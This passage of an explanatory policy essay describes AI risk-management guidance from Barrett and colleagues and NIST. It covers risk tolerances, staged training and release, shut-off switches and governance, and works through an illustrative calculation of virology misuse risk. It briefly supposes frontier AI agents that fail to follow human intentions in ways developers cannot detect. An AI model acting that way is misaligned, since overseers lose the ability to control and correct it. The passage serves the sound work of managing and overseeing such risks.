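A limit can be a number, a description or both. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a company would not build or deploy an AI agent that is capable enough to cause physical or psychological harm and has a substantial chance of not following human intentions in ways the company cannot adequately prevent or detect. This limit covers loss of control, so the company would need a separate one for misuse.

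For frontier models, the guidance suggests leaving a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the limit, just as engineers design a bridge to carry more than the heaviest load they expect.

The developer would also increase the computing power used for training in small steps. Barrett and colleagues recommend at most tripling it at each step and testing after every increase. A company that wanted to use 100 times as much would need five steps. This could slow the company down, but would give it a chance to notice a dangerous ability while that ability was still weak. In 2022 they also suggested installing emergency shut-off switches in data centres, possibly before training begins.

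Another precaution is to give a model only the access it needs. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that developers now routinely connect models to the web, but still see a case for restricting web access for frontier models, whose new abilities could combine with it to enable misuse or loss of control.

The developer would release the model in stages, first through a service that it can monitor and withdraw. It would let people download the model's files only if no substantial harm had emerged over "a sufficient time period" and it was confident enough in its safeguards. The most capable models would need the longest wait, but Barrett and colleagues do not say how long that should be.

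At every major decision, the company would also check whether it should stop. The profile repeats NIST's 2023 advice to stop when catastrophic risks are present. It also quotes NIST's 2024 Generative AI Profile, which extends that advice to cases where "large-scale risks could occur" and suggests having a plan for halting work. The newer wording makes it clearer that a company doesn't have to wait for harm to begin. But a large-scale disaster could occur with almost any frontier model, so the company still has to decide what probability is too high.

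### Govern: responsibility, reporting and review

The company would name the people responsible for each task. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the head of research, who manages the risks of the research team's work, report to the chief executive. The chief risk officer and the head of internal audit would report to the board, so the risk officer could tell the board that a launch was unsafe even if the chief executive wanted to go ahead.

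The guidance also highlights a question from NIST's Playbook about whether the person who receives a concern has the authority to change, limit or stop the use of the system. If not, an employee might report a serious danger to someone who can only pass the message on.

Developers would tell customers, regulators and others about the risk factors they had found, leaving out details that could help an attacker. The 2022 guidance by Barrett and colleagues recommends this even if developers can say only that a possible risk needs more research. The profile also recommends protecting whistleblowers and encourages companies to share reports of near misses.

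The company would also record which safeguards it considered and why it chose or rejected each one, which would help an auditor tell whether the choice was deliberate. It would hold reviews at least once a year. A review before each large training run would be especially valuable, because the company could still avoid the run's cost and danger.

### A worked example

This is an illustrative example with imaginary numbers. A frontier developer has trained a model that is good at virology. In the scenario, someone uses the model to make and release a pathogen that kills more than 1,000 people.

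The developer will tolerate at most a one-in-a-million chance of such an event each year. Its experts cannot agree on a single estimate of the risk, so they break the scenario into steps and give a low and a high figure for each.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people a year who seriously try to use the model for this | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that such a person gets past the safeguards | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
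| Chance that the model's help then turns a failed attempt into a working weapon | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that the weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| **Chance of the disaster per year** | **1 in 10 million** | **1 in 10,000** |

The experts disagree by a factor of ten on each of the last three steps, so their final estimates, which multiply the steps together, differ by a factor of 1,000. These estimates range from a tenth of the tolerance to 100 times the tolerance.

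A manager can't justify passing the model by using only the low figure, or by arguing that the range includes the tolerance. The next table shows why. It gives the average chance of disaster for different levels of confidence in the low estimate, assuming that one of the two estimates is right.

| Confidence that the low estimate is right | Average chance per year | Compared with the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
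| 50% | About 1 in 20,000 | 50 times as high |
| 90% | About 1 in 100,000 | 10 times as high |
| 99% | About 1 in 910,000 | 10% too high |
| 99.9% | About 1 in 5 million | A fifth as high |

The developer would have to be more than 99% sure of the low estimate for the average to fall within its tolerance. The high estimate therefore determines the decision unless the developer has strong evidence against it.

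The two possible mistakes also differ in severity. Releasing the model could kill thousands of people if the high estimate is right, whereas waiting when the low estimate is right loses the developer money and delays a model useful to the public. That delay may also do serious harm, for instance if the model would have helped researchers find a vaccine.

The experts should have to justify each step of the high estimate, so that others can challenge specific figures and nobody can block a model with an invented number.

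### What evidence could change the decision?

To meet the tolerance, the developer has to reduce the high estimate by a factor of 100. It could start by testing the safeguards. Suppose 300 outside testers, each as skilled and persistent as a real attacker, all fail to get past them. If one attacker in 100 could succeed, the chance of this result would be only about 5%. The developer could then reduce its high figure for that step from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, which would lower the high estimate for the disaster to 1 in 100,000 a year.

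These have to be 300 separate people or teams using a wide range of methods, because 300 similar requests from a single team provide much weaker evidence.

The developer still needs another factor of ten. It could try to show that the model gives attackers less help than feared, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to show this. A trial would need about 3,000 participants with access to the model to support a figure of 1 in 1,000, even if it found no case in which AI turned failure into success. The developer would probably have to rely partly on expert judgement about which laboratory skills the model cannot supply.

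If that evidence were convincing, the high estimate would fall to exactly one in a million a year, which would meet the tolerance but leave no margin of safety. A tenfold margin would require the high figure for the last step to fall to its low value too.

Changing the product may be easier than proving that it is already safe. The developer could offer advanced virology help only to laboratories whose identity it had checked. If this reduced serious attempts with access to that help from one a year to one a century, the high estimate would fall by the required factor of 100 without a new trial. The developer would need evidence that impostors could not pass the checks. It would also have to protect the model's files, because anyone who stole them could bypass the checks.

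If nothing brings the high estimate down far enough, the developer should not release the model in this form. It could remove the dangerous ability and test the model again, or keep the model off the market. An unreleased model would still pose a risk, because employees could misuse it and outsiders could steal it, so the developer would also need to secure its files and limit which staff can use it.

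The developer's record of the decision might look like this:

| Entry | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Person responsible | Chief risk officer, with authority to block release |
| Tolerance | One event in a million years |
| Current estimate | Between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Decision | No release; build identity checks and commission outside tests |
| Condition for release | Outside reviewers agree that the high estimate is within the tolerance |
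| Triggers for reassessment | Someone defeats the safeguards, the files leak, or new tools make laboratory work much easier |
| Next review | In three months, or sooner after a trigger |

### Who chooses the tolerance?

The decision depends as much on the developer's risk tolerance as on the evidence. If the developer had chosen a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, it could have released the model immediately. With 1 in 100,000, the limit Wasil and colleagues used for biological weapons when illustrating their proposal, the high estimate would have had to fall tenfold, and the 300 testers could have been enough.

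Barrett and colleagues want a company's risk limits to reflect both its own tolerance and "broadly recognized notions of unacceptable risks" to users, communities, society and the planet. They do not say who could decide which risks count as unacceptable, so in practice the company would set its own limits.

The Berkeley team recognised this gap in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published in Tech Policy Press. It called for further work on standards, including criteria for unacceptable risk. It also called on governments to make the standards mandatory and give regulators enough authority and money to enforce them.

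Even a regulator might need more than one tolerance. The one in the example is the same for an attack that kills 1,001 people and a pandemic that kills 10 million. To keep the expected number of deaths equal, the limit for 10 million deaths would have to be 10,000 times as strict as the limit for 1,000, or one event in 10 billion years. No test could demonstrate such a low probability. For the largest disasters, a rule about capabilities may be more practical, such as a ban on releasing any model that gives novices substantial help with a pandemic pathogen.

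### How much evidence is enough, and when may work resume?

The profile tells developers to prevent risks with a "substantial probability" of catastrophe and to wait for a "sufficient level of confidence" before making a model downloadable. Reasonable people could interpret both phrases very differently. Suppose nine experts estimate that the yearly risk in the example is less than 1 in a million, and the tenth estimates 1 in 10,000. The developer could release the model if it followed the majority, but not if it averaged the estimates or treated the tenth expert's figure as the high estimate.

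NIST could reduce this problem by asking companies to state their method before collecting the estimates. It could also recommend that outside reviewers examine the highest plausible estimate, because a company's own staff may find it easier to dismiss an expert whose view would delay a product.

NIST's advice on stopping also does not explain how to tell when the risks are "sufficiently managed" and work may resume. A company that has paused for six months will be under pressure to decide that it has done enough.

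This would be harder if another company released an equally dangerous model during the pause. The first developer could argue that its model now adds almost no risk, since attackers can use the other one. It might be right about the added risk, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. A second model also gives attackers another set of safeguards to try to bypass. A condition for resuming should therefore specify whether a competitor's release counts, and the company should write it before it knows what its competitors will do.
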